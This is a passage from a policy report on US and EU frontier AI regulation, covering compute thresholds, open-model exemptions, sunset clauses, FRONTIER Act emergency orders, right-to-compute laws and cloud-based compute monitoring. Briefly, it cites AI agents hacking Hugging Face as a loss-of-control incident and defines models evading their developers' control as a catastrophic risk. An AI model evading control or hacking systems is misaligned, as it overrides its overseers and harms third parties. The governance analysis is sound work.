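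The bill treats openness partly as a source of risk, since it lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a substantial modification. It also doesn't count information toward catastrophic risk if people can already get it elsewhere, unless the other source is a foundation model. A closed laboratory therefore couldn't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that an open model gives the same one. The rescinded Diffusion Framework, by contrast, dropped controls on closed models once an open model had matched them.

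### Whether a university could reach the thresholds

New York's exemption would matter little if no university could train a model with 10^26 FLOP. The training times below use the chip speed and utilization from the earlier cost estimates and assume that one project has the whole machine.

| Machine | AI chips | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
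| Princeton University's cluster of H100 chips | 300 | 13 days | 3.6 years | 36 years |
| Isambard-AI, run by the University of Bristol | 5,448 | 17 hours | 10 weeks | 2 years |
| Alps, run by ETH Zurich's supercomputing center | 10,752 | 9 hours | 5 weeks | 1 year |

An ordinary university cluster falls far short of either threshold. Isambard-AI and Alps could exceed the EU threshold, but they are national facilities that serve many research groups, and giving one project the whole of Alps for a year is hardly realistic. Renting the compute for a 10^26 FLOP run would cost about $160 million.

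The closest example is Apertus, an open model that ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing center released in September 2025. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The formula 6 × parameters × tokens gives about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly two-thirds of the EU threshold of 10^25 but a sixteenth of the American threshold of 10^26. Universities can therefore approach the EU threshold with national support, but the American one is out of reach for now. If chip performance per dollar keeps growing at its recent pace, a machine that costs as much as the center's Alps supercomputer could do a 10^26 run in about seven weeks by 2031.

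For now, the American threshold protects academics by itself, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues such thresholds should. The EU's research exemption matters more because the act's basic duties start at a much lower level. The Commission generally presumes that a model is general-purpose if it was trained with about 10^23 FLOP or more. Princeton's cluster could perform that much computation in two weeks, and renting the equivalent compute costs roughly $160,000.

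### For and against exempting open models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, outside researchers can examine how it works, repeat each other's experiments and look for flaws that the developer missed. With a closed model, they need the developer's permission, and the developer can change or withdraw the model during a study. Open models also let small companies build products without paying a large laboratory or depending on its terms. The EU's recitals give similar reasons for the exemption, and add that open models already provide much of the transparency that the documentation rules are meant to ensure.

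The argument against exempting open models is that nobody can recall published weights. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model can block certain requests, close users' accounts or shut the model down. If the weights are public, it can only ask people to delete their copies. Users can also remove safety training cheaply, as happened with Llama 2 Chat. An emergency order like the one in the FRONTIER Act would do little about copies on thousands of private computers, many of them abroad.

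How much this matters depends on how capable open models are. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In January 2026, it found that Chinese models, which by then included most of the leading open ones, had lagged the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Both figures come from benchmark scores, which may overstate the abilities of models trained with public tests in mind, so the real gap could be longer.

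Even a gap of a year would leave little time to prepare defenses, especially against biological weapons. A complete exemption for open models would free developers from scrutiny just before a release that they can't undo.

The better approach is to exempt open developers only from duties that publication makes redundant. A developer that has published its weights has less need to give other companies a separate description of the model. But publication doesn't replace safety tests, and it makes testing before release more important. The EU's exemption roughly follows this division. Its main weakness is that it relies on the 10^25 threshold to identify dangerous models. The Commission can designate smaller models, but this helps only if it does so before the weights are public.

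### Fundamental research in export control

Under American export law, people can export technical knowledge without leaving the country. If a professor in Ohio explains a controlled technology to a foreign graduate student, the law treats this as an export to the student's home country. Applied strictly, the rule would require licenses for much of the work in university engineering departments.

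In the early 1980s, officials worried about Soviet spying pressed scientists to withhold unclassified work, and in 1982 researchers withdrew more than 100 papers from an optics conference in San Diego. President Reagan settled the dispute in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189, which keeps the results of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires secrecy, the government should classify the work. Fundamental research means basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely.

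The directive has lasted through every administration since. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, reaffirmed it in November 2001, when the government had strong reasons to want more secrecy. The export regulations contain a matching exclusion.

But a university can lose the exclusion if it signs a contract that lets a sponsor veto publication or bars foreign staff, because the work may then no longer count as fundamental research. A survey by two university associations in 2003 and 2004 found 138 cases of troublesome restrictions in research awards at just 20 institutions. Officials had therefore narrowed the exclusion in practice without changing the directive.

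Mixing academic and commercial work can expose researchers to prosecution, as it did John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee. Roth worked with a small company on an Air Force project to develop plasma devices for drones, and gave a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to restricted data. A jury convicted him in 2008, and he received a four-year prison sentence. His university post did not protect him, because the project's terms restricted who could see the data.

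This test is easier to apply than the EU's "sole purpose" test because it depends less on a researcher's motives than on whether the researcher is free to publish. An AI law could use it for papers and training methods. It would work badly for model weights because it would reward developers for publishing them, which cannot be undone.

### Published information and encryption

Export rules also generally exclude information that anyone has published without restrictions. Controlling information that is already public burdens honest people without keeping it secret. The exclusion can still seem odd, since a company might need a license to send a design to one foreign customer but not to post the same design online for everyone.

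Officials have narrowed the exclusion for files that people can use directly to make something dangerous. Since 2020, the rules have continued to control certain files for making firearms even after someone posts them online, if the files are ready to run on a 3D printer or similar machine. Model weights resemble these files more than a scientific paper, because a user can run them without understanding how they work. The firearms rule is therefore a precedent for controlling weights while leaving research papers uncontrolled.

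An earlier exemption covered open-source encryption software. In the 1990s, an American could send a printed book of encryption code abroad but needed a license to export the same code on a disk. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued the government, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the licensing system violated free speech. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but in January 2000 the Commerce Department changed its rules. Anyone could now post open-source encryption code without a license if they sent the government a copy or the code's internet address.

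This exemption lasted, and in 2021 the department expanded it by dropping the notice requirement for code that uses standard encryption methods, keeping it only for nonstandard ones. Software companies wanted the freedom to sell secure products, and foreign programmers could already write strong encryption, so restoring the old controls would have hurt American firms without keeping the technology from anyone.

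The comparison with AI is imperfect because encryption mainly protects people and was widely available abroad by 2000, while a new open model may be the first to give the public a dangerous ability. The notice requirement is still worth copying. Developers could send a regulator a model's training compute and safety test results a few weeks before publishing its weights, if the model was trained with more than some modest amount of compute. That would require almost nothing of a university and give officials a chance to object while the model was still private.

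## Sunset clauses and forced renewal

Thresholds and exemptions limit whom a rule covers, while a sunset clause limits how long it lasts. A law with a sunset clause ends on a set date unless its supporters can pass a renewal, so opponents don't have to pass a new law to repeal it, as they would with an ordinary law.

Sunset clauses matter most when legislators are divided. In the US Senate, it normally takes 60 of 100 votes to end debate on a bill. If 45 senators oppose an AI law, they can't repeal it, but they can block its renewal. A sunset clause therefore makes it easier to end a rule that has spread to small developers, but also easier to end one that works well.

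Legislators can put an end date on a whole law, on one power within it, or on a single order an official issues. When a whole law lapses, companies' duties and the regulator's powers normally end together. When one power lapses, the rest of the law continues. When an order lapses, the company it restricted is no longer bound by it, but the official can still issue new orders.

### End dates in the AI bills

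In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft, *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its transparency duties, audits and limits on state laws would have ended three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. The same deadline applied to the Commerce Department's power to write transparency regulations and to the legal mandate of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's AI testing office. The whistleblower section had no end date.

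Trahan's office said in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) that ending the limits on state laws after three years would force Congress "to remain engaged". Having the federal duties expire with those limits was sensible. Federal preemption blocks a state law without repealing it, so California, New York and Illinois could probably have enforced their own frontier laws again as soon as the federal one lapsed. Companies that prefer one national rule to several state ones would also have had reason to support renewing the federal duties.

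Small developers might have been worse off after a lapse. California's AB 2013 requires model developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the draft would have overridden that law and limited transparency reporting to frontier developers. Once the override expired, start-ups and open-source programmers would have had to comply with AB 2013 again. A sunset clause can therefore extend AI rules to more developers if the expiring provision had overridden another government's law.

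The FRONTIER Act appeared seven weeks later and was developed from the same framework, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The official summary from Rep. Trahan's office lists no general sunset and gives no reason for dropping the earlier ones. The section on state laws has no end date either. One possible reason is that the new bill restricts the states less. The June draft blocked any state law specifically regulating the development of AI models, while the July bill blocks only new duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting.

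The sponsors may also have been thinking of the private organizations that would check developers' safety work. The June draft gave large developers a year to hire a licensed verifier and ended the requirement two years after that. Few people would start a specialized firm for a market that might disappear so soon.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal (U.S. Senate, 2025), would create an Energy Department program to test systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. But the bill sets no end date for developers' duty to take part or for the ban on deploying a system without taking part. Read literally, the ban would continue after the program closed, when nobody could comply. A court would probably treat the duty as finished, but Congress could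 avoid the question by ending the program, the duty and the ban on the same date.

| Provision | When it ends | Who can renew it |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft: transparency, audits, limits on state laws | 3 years after enactment | Congress |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill: testing program | 7 years after enactment | Congress |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill: duty to take part, ban on deployment | No end date | Not applicable |
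| FRONTIER Act: general duties, limits on state laws | No end date | Not applicable |
| FRONTIER Act: provisional emergency order | 45 days at most | Nobody, unless the facts have materially changed |
| FRONTIER Act: final emergency order | 90 days | Secretary of Commerce, on a new finding |

### Orders that last 45 or 90 days

The FRONTIER Act is permanent, but its emergency orders expire. Under the U.S. House text, the Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order after a preliminary judgment that a frontier model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. To replace it with a final order, the Secretary would have to make a written finding with supporting facts while the provisional order was still in force. Together, the two orders could suspend a model for up to 135 days before the Secretary had to justify an extension.

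The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from receiving the request to decide. If both used all their time, the decision would come on day 40, leaving the Secretary five days to issue a final order. A developer that applied on the first day would get a decision by day 31, and the provisional order would end within a week of the decision. The Secretary couldn't gain more time by issuing a second provisional order based on the same facts.

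A final order is easier to prolong. The Secretary could renew it for 90 days at a time, as often as necessary, by making a new finding based on current facts. The weakness is that the same official issues the order and decides whether to renew it. Similarly, under the National Emergencies Act, a national emergency ends after a year unless the President renews it. Presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in November 1979 every year for more than four decades.

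The FRONTIER Act makes renewal harder than that. The Secretary would have to publish each renewal, with redactions, and send it to Congress within three days. The developer could challenge every renewal in court. It could also ask the Secretary to end the order early, and the Secretary would have to answer within 14 days and lift the order if the danger had passed. But a judge could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, so a developer with a merely debatable case would probably lose. Congress could strengthen the limit by requiring court approval after the second or third renewal.

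### Two surveillance powers

The best-known American sunsets come from surveillance law. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the September 11 attacks, gave 16 surveillance provisions an end date in 2005. In 2006, after two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent. One of the two exceptions was section 215, which let the FBI obtain court orders for business records and other "tangible things" relevant to a terrorism investigation.

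Congress renewed section 215 again in 2010 and 2011 without changing it. The National Security Agency was then secretly using it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, and many legislators who voted for renewal did not know this. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, revealed the program in 2013. A federal oversight board then criticized the program, and in May 2015 an appeals court held that section 215 had never authorized it.

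The section was due to expire on 1 June 2015. After a lapse of about a day, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection and extended the rest of the power to late 2019. Without the deadline, supporters of bulk collection could have kept the old text by blocking any change. But the earlier renewals had not stopped the program, because most legislators lacked the information they needed. After a last short extension, the power lapsed again in March 2020. The House and Senate passed different renewal bills and never agreed on one.

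Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has a similar history. Congress added it in 2008 to let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. This collection also picks up messages that Americans send to those foreigners. Congress renewed the section in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The digital rights group EFF (2026) has used each renewal to call for a warrant requirement before the FBI searches the data for Americans' messages.

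The 2024 renewal added limits on those searches after years of improper ones, but the House rejected a warrant requirement in a 212–212 vote. The renewal also widened the definition of companies the government can compel to help. A forced renewal therefore gives an opportunity to people who want to expand a power as well as to those who want to limit it.

Congress responded to the next deadline, in April 2026, with two short extensions (Brennan Center, *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027*). A Senate vote to take up another renewal failed on 5 June, when seven Republicans joined the Democrats (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). On 11 June the House failed to pass a short extension (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026). Section 702 lapsed the next day for the first time since 2008,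 and Congress had not renewed it by 18 July (ModernAction, *Congress has not renewed a major surveillance law after Section 702 lapsed*, 2026).

### Powers that continue after expiry

Surveillance continued after the lapse because a court approves the program each year, and the law lets collection continue until that approval runs out. The court had already approved it through March 2027, according to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026). McDaniel explained in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026) that companies therefore still had to hand over data. Some legislators feared that a company would stop cooperating while it challenged this in court, though advocates on all sides expected such a challenge to fail.

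This kind of overlap means investigators don't have to abandon their work the moment a law lapses, but it also weakens the deadline. If a power continues for nine months after its legal basis has expired, its supporters have less reason to accept reforms in exchange for renewal.

Presidents kept export controls in force for years after the statute behind them expired. The Export Administration Act of 1979 lapsed several times, including from 1994 to 2000, so the licensing system that covered Apple's Power Mac G4 in 1999 relied on emergency powers. Congress then revived the act only until August 2001. As it expired, President Bush declared a national emergency and continued the controls under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. He and his successors renewed that emergency every year until Congress passed a permanent export control law in 2018.

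Congress had put an end date in the export control act so that it would have to reconsider the system, but after the act expired, the executive ran the controls for 17 years without a new act. Exporters and officials had good reason to want continuity, because a sudden end to the controls would have let anyone ship sensitive technology abroad. The President ordered officials to follow the expired act's provisions as far as the law allowed, so the act's limits on the executive lasted largely because the executive chose to keep them.

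Texas Governor Greg Abbott did the same thing on a smaller scale in 2019. When the legislature failed to renew the state's plumbing board, he kept it open with an executive order that relied on his disaster powers after Hurricane Harvey.

The duties in a compute reporting law could continue after the law expires. President Biden's 2023 reporting order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, instead of a new statute. If a compute reporting law expired, a later President might try to use the same act to continue its duties, with a threshold that Congress had not approved. Congress could prevent this by stating in the sunset clause that officials may not use other laws to impose the expired duties.

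### Learning from a trial or inviting a bargain

In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the law professor Jacob Gersen defends end dates for laws as a way to deal with uncertainty. When legislators respond to a new danger, they know little about its size or how well their remedy will work. A temporary law lets them act at once and decide again later, with evidence from the first few years. It also limits the damage if they have overreacted to a recent shock.

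The argument suits frontier AI well, but the June draft left little time to learn from experience. If Congress had enacted it on 1 January 2027, large developers would have had until January 2028 to publish safety frameworks and hire verifiers, and the rules would have lapsed in January 2030. The director of the AI center would have had to report to Congress each January from 2028, with recommendations for updating the definitions. The 2028 report would have come before most frameworks had been tried, and the 2030 report would have arrived as the law expired. Legislators would have had to rely mainly on the 2029 report, which would have covered about one year of experience.

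The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would do better on this point. It would require its testing program to start within 90 days and the Energy Secretary to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. The first plan could draw on only nine months of testing, but the Secretary would have to update it every year until the program ended.

Law professor Rebecca Kysar argues in *Lasting Legislation* (2011) that temporary laws encourage lobbying, because each deadline lets legislators collect attention and campaign donations from the groups that depend on renewal, and lets those groups ask for something more. Congress created a temporary tax credit for corporate research in 1981 and extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. One reply is that a company should pay less to obtain a benefit for two years than forever. But companies still have to hire lobbyists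 for every renewal, which small firms can rarely afford.

The bargaining can also involve matters unrelated to the law. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) blames the lapse of section 702 on President Trump's attempt to tie its renewal to a voting bill. The trade group ASA's *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash Over Extension* (2026) also describes a dispute over his choice of Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence. EPIC, a privacy group, blames Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on reforms. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) blames the Democrats and calls for renewal "without harmful new restrictions".

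In 2017, Texas Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick held up a routine bill that would have kept the state's medical board and several other agencies operating. He wanted the governor to call a special session on a bill about which public bathrooms transgender people could use, and the governor did.

Popular laws can lapse too. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from lawsuits when they share details of hacking threats, had broad support in both parties. It still expired on 30 September 2025, when Congress failed to pass the spending bill that would have extended it. Congress revived it in November for 11 weeks. As of June 2026, it was due to expire again at the end of September, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The June AI draft would have extended it to 2035, as Rep. Trahan's office explains, so the sponsors apparently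 did not think this law needed a vote every three years.

The experience of state governments gives some support to both professors. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and 35 other states followed within about five years. Under these laws an agency closes on a set date unless legislators renew it, usually after a formal review. Texas, which began its reviews in 1977, has abolished about 40 agencies and merged or transferred roughly 50 more. Across the states, reviews took a lot of time, and legislators kept most of the agencies they reviewed, often with changes. By 1990 about a dozen states had repealed or suspended their sunset laws, according to a survey by the political scientist Richard Kearney.

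Gersen's case is stronger for government powers than for companies' safety duties. Intelligence agencies fight hard to renew a surveillance power, and can point out that more than 60% of the President's daily briefing relies on section 702. An AI developer that dislikes publishing a safety framework wants that duty to lapse, and needs only enough allies to block a renewal vote. The public would benefit from renewal but might not notice the deadline. Tying the duties to the limits on state laws, as the June draft did, would partly solve this problem because large developers would also lose something if the duties lapsed.

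### Limits that expire with the powers

A sunset can also remove rules that protect people. The sunset that ended section 702 also repealed the rest of Title VII of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, including sections 703 to 705, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Section 704 had required intelligence agencies to get a court order before targeting an American abroad. Before 2008, an executive order required only the attorney general's approval. The lapse seems to have brought back that weaker protection for new targets.

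Legislators had handled section 215 more carefully. When it expired, its sunset clause restored the text from before the Patriot Act instead of deleting the section. Investigators kept a narrower power, which covered only a few kinds of business, such as car rental firms and storage companies, and required specific facts linking the records to a suspected foreign agent.

The June AI draft had the same defect as Title VII. It barred governments from regulating developers with information the developers had shared with the AI center, and it barred the center from publishing that information without consent. But the section containing these protections would have expired after three years, while the records would have remained in government files. Freedom-of-information law would still have protected trade secrets, but a state agency that obtained the records might then have used them against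 the companies that had supplied them. The verifiers' protection from lawsuits would also have ended, and the draft did not specify whether they would stay protected for work they had already done.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power shows why a sunset clause isn't always a safeguard. The bill makes its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress added a three-year sunset to that section, the Secretary's power to issue 90-day orders would expire, but so would the ban on using other laws. A President could then look for an older statute with no time limit and no right to a hearing, so the ban should continue even if the power ends.

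In each of these cases, drafters could solve the problem by listing which provisions survive the sunset. Limits on how officials may use data should last as long as the government keeps the data, or the law could require officials to delete it when the power expires. Penalties need no special clause, because a general federal statute already preserves liability for violations committed while a temporary law was in force.

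### What happens to the threshold

Even a three-year sunset would be too slow to keep a fixed compute threshold up to date. If recent trends continued, the largest training run would by then be 125 times as large as today's, and a 10^26 run would cost about $48 million, less than a third of today's estimate. After the seven years in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the same run would cost about $10 million, which many start-ups could pay. The bill would let the Energy Secretary propose a new definition sooner, but the definition would take effect only if Congress approved it by resolution.

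Legislators may also renew a law without reviewing its compute threshold. Congress often extends an expiring law by changing only the expiration date, especially when it is running late, as it did twice with section 702 in spring 2026. An AI law renewed that way would keep its old threshold for another three years.

Congress could instead let the threshold expire and keep the duties. For example, the law might set the threshold at 10^26 operations for two years. Unless legislators voted for something else, the threshold would then rise automatically to a tenth of the largest known training run, if that was higher. If Congress missed the deadline, the law would stay in force, small developers would gain protection, and the largest developers would still have to publish their safety frameworks. Regulators would still need the power to designate individual dangerous models.

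## Narrow purposes and limits on data collection in compute rules

Thresholds and end dates do little to stop officials from using a power for new purposes or collecting more information under it. Legislators can guard against this by stating in the law what each power is for and what records officials may collect and keep. The FRONTIER Act defines the purposes of its powers fairly well but does a poor job of limiting records.

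### What counts as a catastrophe

The bill's figures of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, are only part of its definition of catastrophic risk. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- It gives help that isn't publicly available with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
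- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude most harms that people blame on AI. Biased hiring software, copyright infringement and lost jobs can't be catastrophic risks under the bill, however much they cost. If a model helped a thousand fraudsters steal $2 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the limit. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage. The bill also excludes lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

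No official could widen this definition by regulation. The safety frameworks, summaries of internal risks and emergency orders all depend on it, so an administration would need a new law to use them against political bias in chatbots.

Some of the wording is still loose. The bill doesn't define "cyber weapon" or set a minimum probability for a "foreseeable and material" risk. The $1 billion figure isn't indexed for inflation, and at least one cyberattack may already have exceeded it. The White House estimated that NotPetya, a 2017 malware attack, caused about $10 billion in damage, though much of that was lost business, which might not count as damage to property.

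California's SB 53 has almost the same definition of catastrophic risk. The two texts differ more in which incidents developers must report.

| Subject | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | "Expert-level" help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Help that isn't publicly available with the same weapons or a cyber weapon |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury | Always reportable |
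| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury | Always reportable |

California's injury condition probably explains why the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell outside SB 53's reporting duty. Under the federal bill, a similar hack would probably be reportable as a loss of control if the model exceeded 10^26 operations. The federal version is better on this point, because officials should hear about a stolen or uncontrolled model before it injures anyone. But the government would then also collect reports on events far short of a catastrophe.

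The text of the FRONTIER Act may change before any vote. Rep. Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add containment provisions after the Hugging Face incident and sought a committee session on the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). None of the AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

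### What officials could add by regulation

Rep. Trahan's office describes the bill's rulemaking authority as "narrow", and it mostly is. The Under Secretary could write rules on listed subjects, such as minimum requirements for safety frameworks, licenses for verifiers and the format of reports. Each rule would need public notice and comment.

Two more open-ended provisions would let the Under Secretary require "any additional information" in incident reports, which developers in every tier must file, and in the reports that very large developers submit after an assessment. Neither limits what that information may concern. An official could use an incident report to ask a start-up for its customer list or the sources of its training data. Congress could close this gap by allowing only questions reasonably necessary to understand the incident or the risk.

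### One route to an emergency order

The FRONTIER Act's exclusive-means clause is meant to stop officials from avoiding the bill's limits by acting under a different law. Any federal action that restricts a frontier developer's frontier model, and is based in substantial part on an imminent catastrophic risk, must follow the bill's procedure, which includes a written finding, a hearing and time limits. No other statute can authorize such an action unless it expressly refers to that section of the bill. An action taken outside the procedure would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to block it.

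Congress learned from surveillance law to write such clauses strictly. In 1978 it made the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and the criminal wiretap laws the exclusive means for electronic surveillance inside the United States. After the September 11 attacks, President Bush authorized wiretaps without the court orders that the act required. The Justice Department later argued that Congress had permitted them when it authorized military force against al-Qaeda. Congress responded in 2008 by specifying that only an express statutory authorization would count. The FRONTIER Act starts from similarly strict wording. But the Bush administration also claimed a constitutional power that no statute could take away, and a clause like this can't settle a dispute over such a power.

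Whether the bill's clause applies also depends on the reason for the restriction. Officials could still limit a model because of a danger that isn't imminent, or because they consider its developer a security risk as a government supplier. If they gave such a reason as a pretext, a court would have to determine the real one.

The clause doesn't protect smaller developers, because it covers only frontier models. If the President believed that a start-up's 6 × 10^25 FLOP model was about to help someone release a virus, neither the bill's emergency power nor its ban on using other laws would apply to that model. The President could try an older emergency statute, and the start-up would have no right to the bill's hearing or its 90-day limit. Extending the clause to all AI models would fix this, as long as Congress also created a lawful way to deal with dangerous models below the threshold.

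The clause doesn't bind states, and the bill's limits on state AI laws don't mention a power to shut down a model. So California could probably still create the emergency shutdown power its November report proposed.

The bill encourages narrow orders. The Secretary of Commerce could limit a suspension to certain uses of a model or to access by certain people, and would have to lift any part of an order that was no longer needed to prevent an imminent catastrophe. A developer could use that duty to challenge an order that was too broad from the start.

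### Right-to-compute laws

Some states have tried to protect computing in general rather than limit AI laws one at a time. Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) covers state and local government actions that restrict the private ownership or use of computing resources for lawful purposes and infringe rights to property and free expression. Such restrictions must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) explains that this standard is strict scrutiny, the hardest test American courts apply to laws that limit fundamental rights.

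The act lists four compelling interests but allows for others: risk policies for critical infrastructure that AI controls, action against fraud and deception, protection from harmful deepfakes, and the prevention of nuisances from data centers. It defines computing resources to include almost anything that handles information, from sensors to quantum software. The original title included a shutdown requirement for AI-controlled critical infrastructure, but the final act requires only a risk management policy.

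If a Montana agency adopted SB 53's rules as a regulation, a court would first have to decide whether a duty to report restricts anyone's use of computers. It might decide that it does, because the Montana act's definition of government actions includes conditions, tests and permits. Preventing mass deaths would surely be a compelling interest, so the outcome would probably depend on whether the rule was narrow enough. A threshold that only companies with $100 million to spend could reach would be much more likely to survive than one that covered gaming computers.

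The act does less to constrain the legislature itself. It is an ordinary statute, so legislators could pass a compute rule next year and exempt that rule from the test. It also says that it doesn't affect federal law, so it couldn't stop the FRONTIER Act. A constitutional amendment would bind later legislatures, but New Hampshire's House rejected one, according to Barkley and Chinault's *Right to Compute Explained*.

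Other states have been slow to follow Montana. In April 2026, ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* noted that New Hampshire would be the second state with such a law. The state's House passed the bill, but the Senate sent it for further study on 14 May, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026). Sponsors have introduced bills in South Carolina and in Ohio, where the Ohio Legislature's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* went to a House committee. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports that South Dakota is also considering the idea and that Idaho's bill failed. Several of the bills resemble the *Right to Compute Act*, a model text from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts bills for state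 legislators.

No court appears to have applied Montana's test yet, but one may soon. In October 2026 the city of Missoula passed an ordinance to stop data centers from expanding within its limits. The council broadened its definition of a data center to close what staff called a "loophole" (Weiss, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations*). CubCloud AI, which was founded in the city, sued in November, arguing that the ban violates the Right to Compute Act (Fairbanks, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*). The city can point to the act's exception for data center nuisances, but it may have to show that noise limits or similar rules would not be enough.

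This first lawsuit is about land use, not a hobbyist's computer or a training run. Vanderby (2026) reports in *How Montana's 'Right to Compute Act' stymies data center regulation* that local officials elsewhere in Montana had already complained that the act weakens their control over unpopular building projects. A right this broad can help large companies at least as much as the individuals it was meant to protect.

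Barkley and Chinault, who support these laws, argue that compute thresholds set a dangerous precedent. They accept that SB 1047's threshold was meant for the largest developers, but say it would have made a lower one easier to adopt later. In their example, a family needs special approval to run a powerful home server. They want governments to punish harmful conduct, not regulate computing capacity.

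The concern about precedent is fair, since a reporting system built for 10^26 operations would also work at 10^23. But punishing conduct afterward is inadequate when a disaster could cause more damage than any company could pay for. Legislators could protect small users more directly by forbidding agencies to require licenses, registration or reports for computing below a stated amount. Small users would then have a clear threshold to rely on, whereas under strict scrutiny they would have to argue their case in court.

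### What a cloud provider can see

The FRONTIER Act and the state laws rely on developers to report themselves. A developer that trained a model above the threshold without reporting it might escape notice, so some researchers want a second source of information. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose getting it from the companies that rent out computing power. They compare these companies to banks that check customers' identities and airlines that keep passenger records.

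Cloud providers already hold billing records and basic data on how customers use their hardware. Heim and colleagues conclude that providers could probably work out from these how much compute a job used and whether it was training a model or running one for users. Providers could not tell what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data.

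| Information | Can the provider tell? | Does a rule with a 10^26 threshold need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity | Partly, from billing records; confirming it takes further checks | Yes, but only for very large customers |
| Total compute | Yes, from records of hardware use | Yes |
| Training or serving users | Probably, though a customer might disguise it | Yes, to leave out companies that only run models |
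| Training data and safety tests | Not without the customer's code and data | No; audits can cover them once a developer is known |

A frontier rule could therefore start with a single number. At the chip speed and utilization assumed in the report's earlier cost estimates, one H100 chip would take about 94 million hours to perform 10^26 FLOP. If providers checked only customers that used at least a tenth of those chip-hours in a year, they would check accounts spending roughly $16 million or more at current estimated prices. A university group running eight chips day and night would need more than 130 years to use that tenth.

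The count would miss some developers. A customer could split its work among several providers, so a regulator would have to combine their records to see the total. Companies that own their data centers aren't anyone's customers, so Heim and colleagues would require them to report their internal use in the same way. Reinforcement learning also makes classification harder, because generating a model's attempts at tasks can look like ordinary use of the model.

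Heim and colleagues want the system to respect privacy, but some of the uses they list could widen its purpose. They suggest that governments could use the records to study national computing trends and environmental effects as well as to detect unreported training. They also suggest that providers might refuse service to unlicensed developers or disable AI systems that break the rules. Some of these uses may be worthwhile, but a law meant only to find frontier developers should name that purpose and require new legislation for any other.

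### The 2024 proposal on cloud customers

The United States came close to adopting such a system. Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers report foreign customers that trained highly capable models. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have required both those reports and identity checks on foreign customers. Providers would have collected names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, and kept the records for two years after an account closed.

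The training reports would have concerned only large models that could assist malicious cyber activity, but the identity checks had no minimum amount of compute, so they would have applied to a student abroad who rented one small server. Providers would also have had to ask American customers enough questions to establish that they weren't foreign. Sastry and colleagues' guardrail, which would limit identity checks to buyers of very large amounts of AI computing, would have removed nearly all of this screening.

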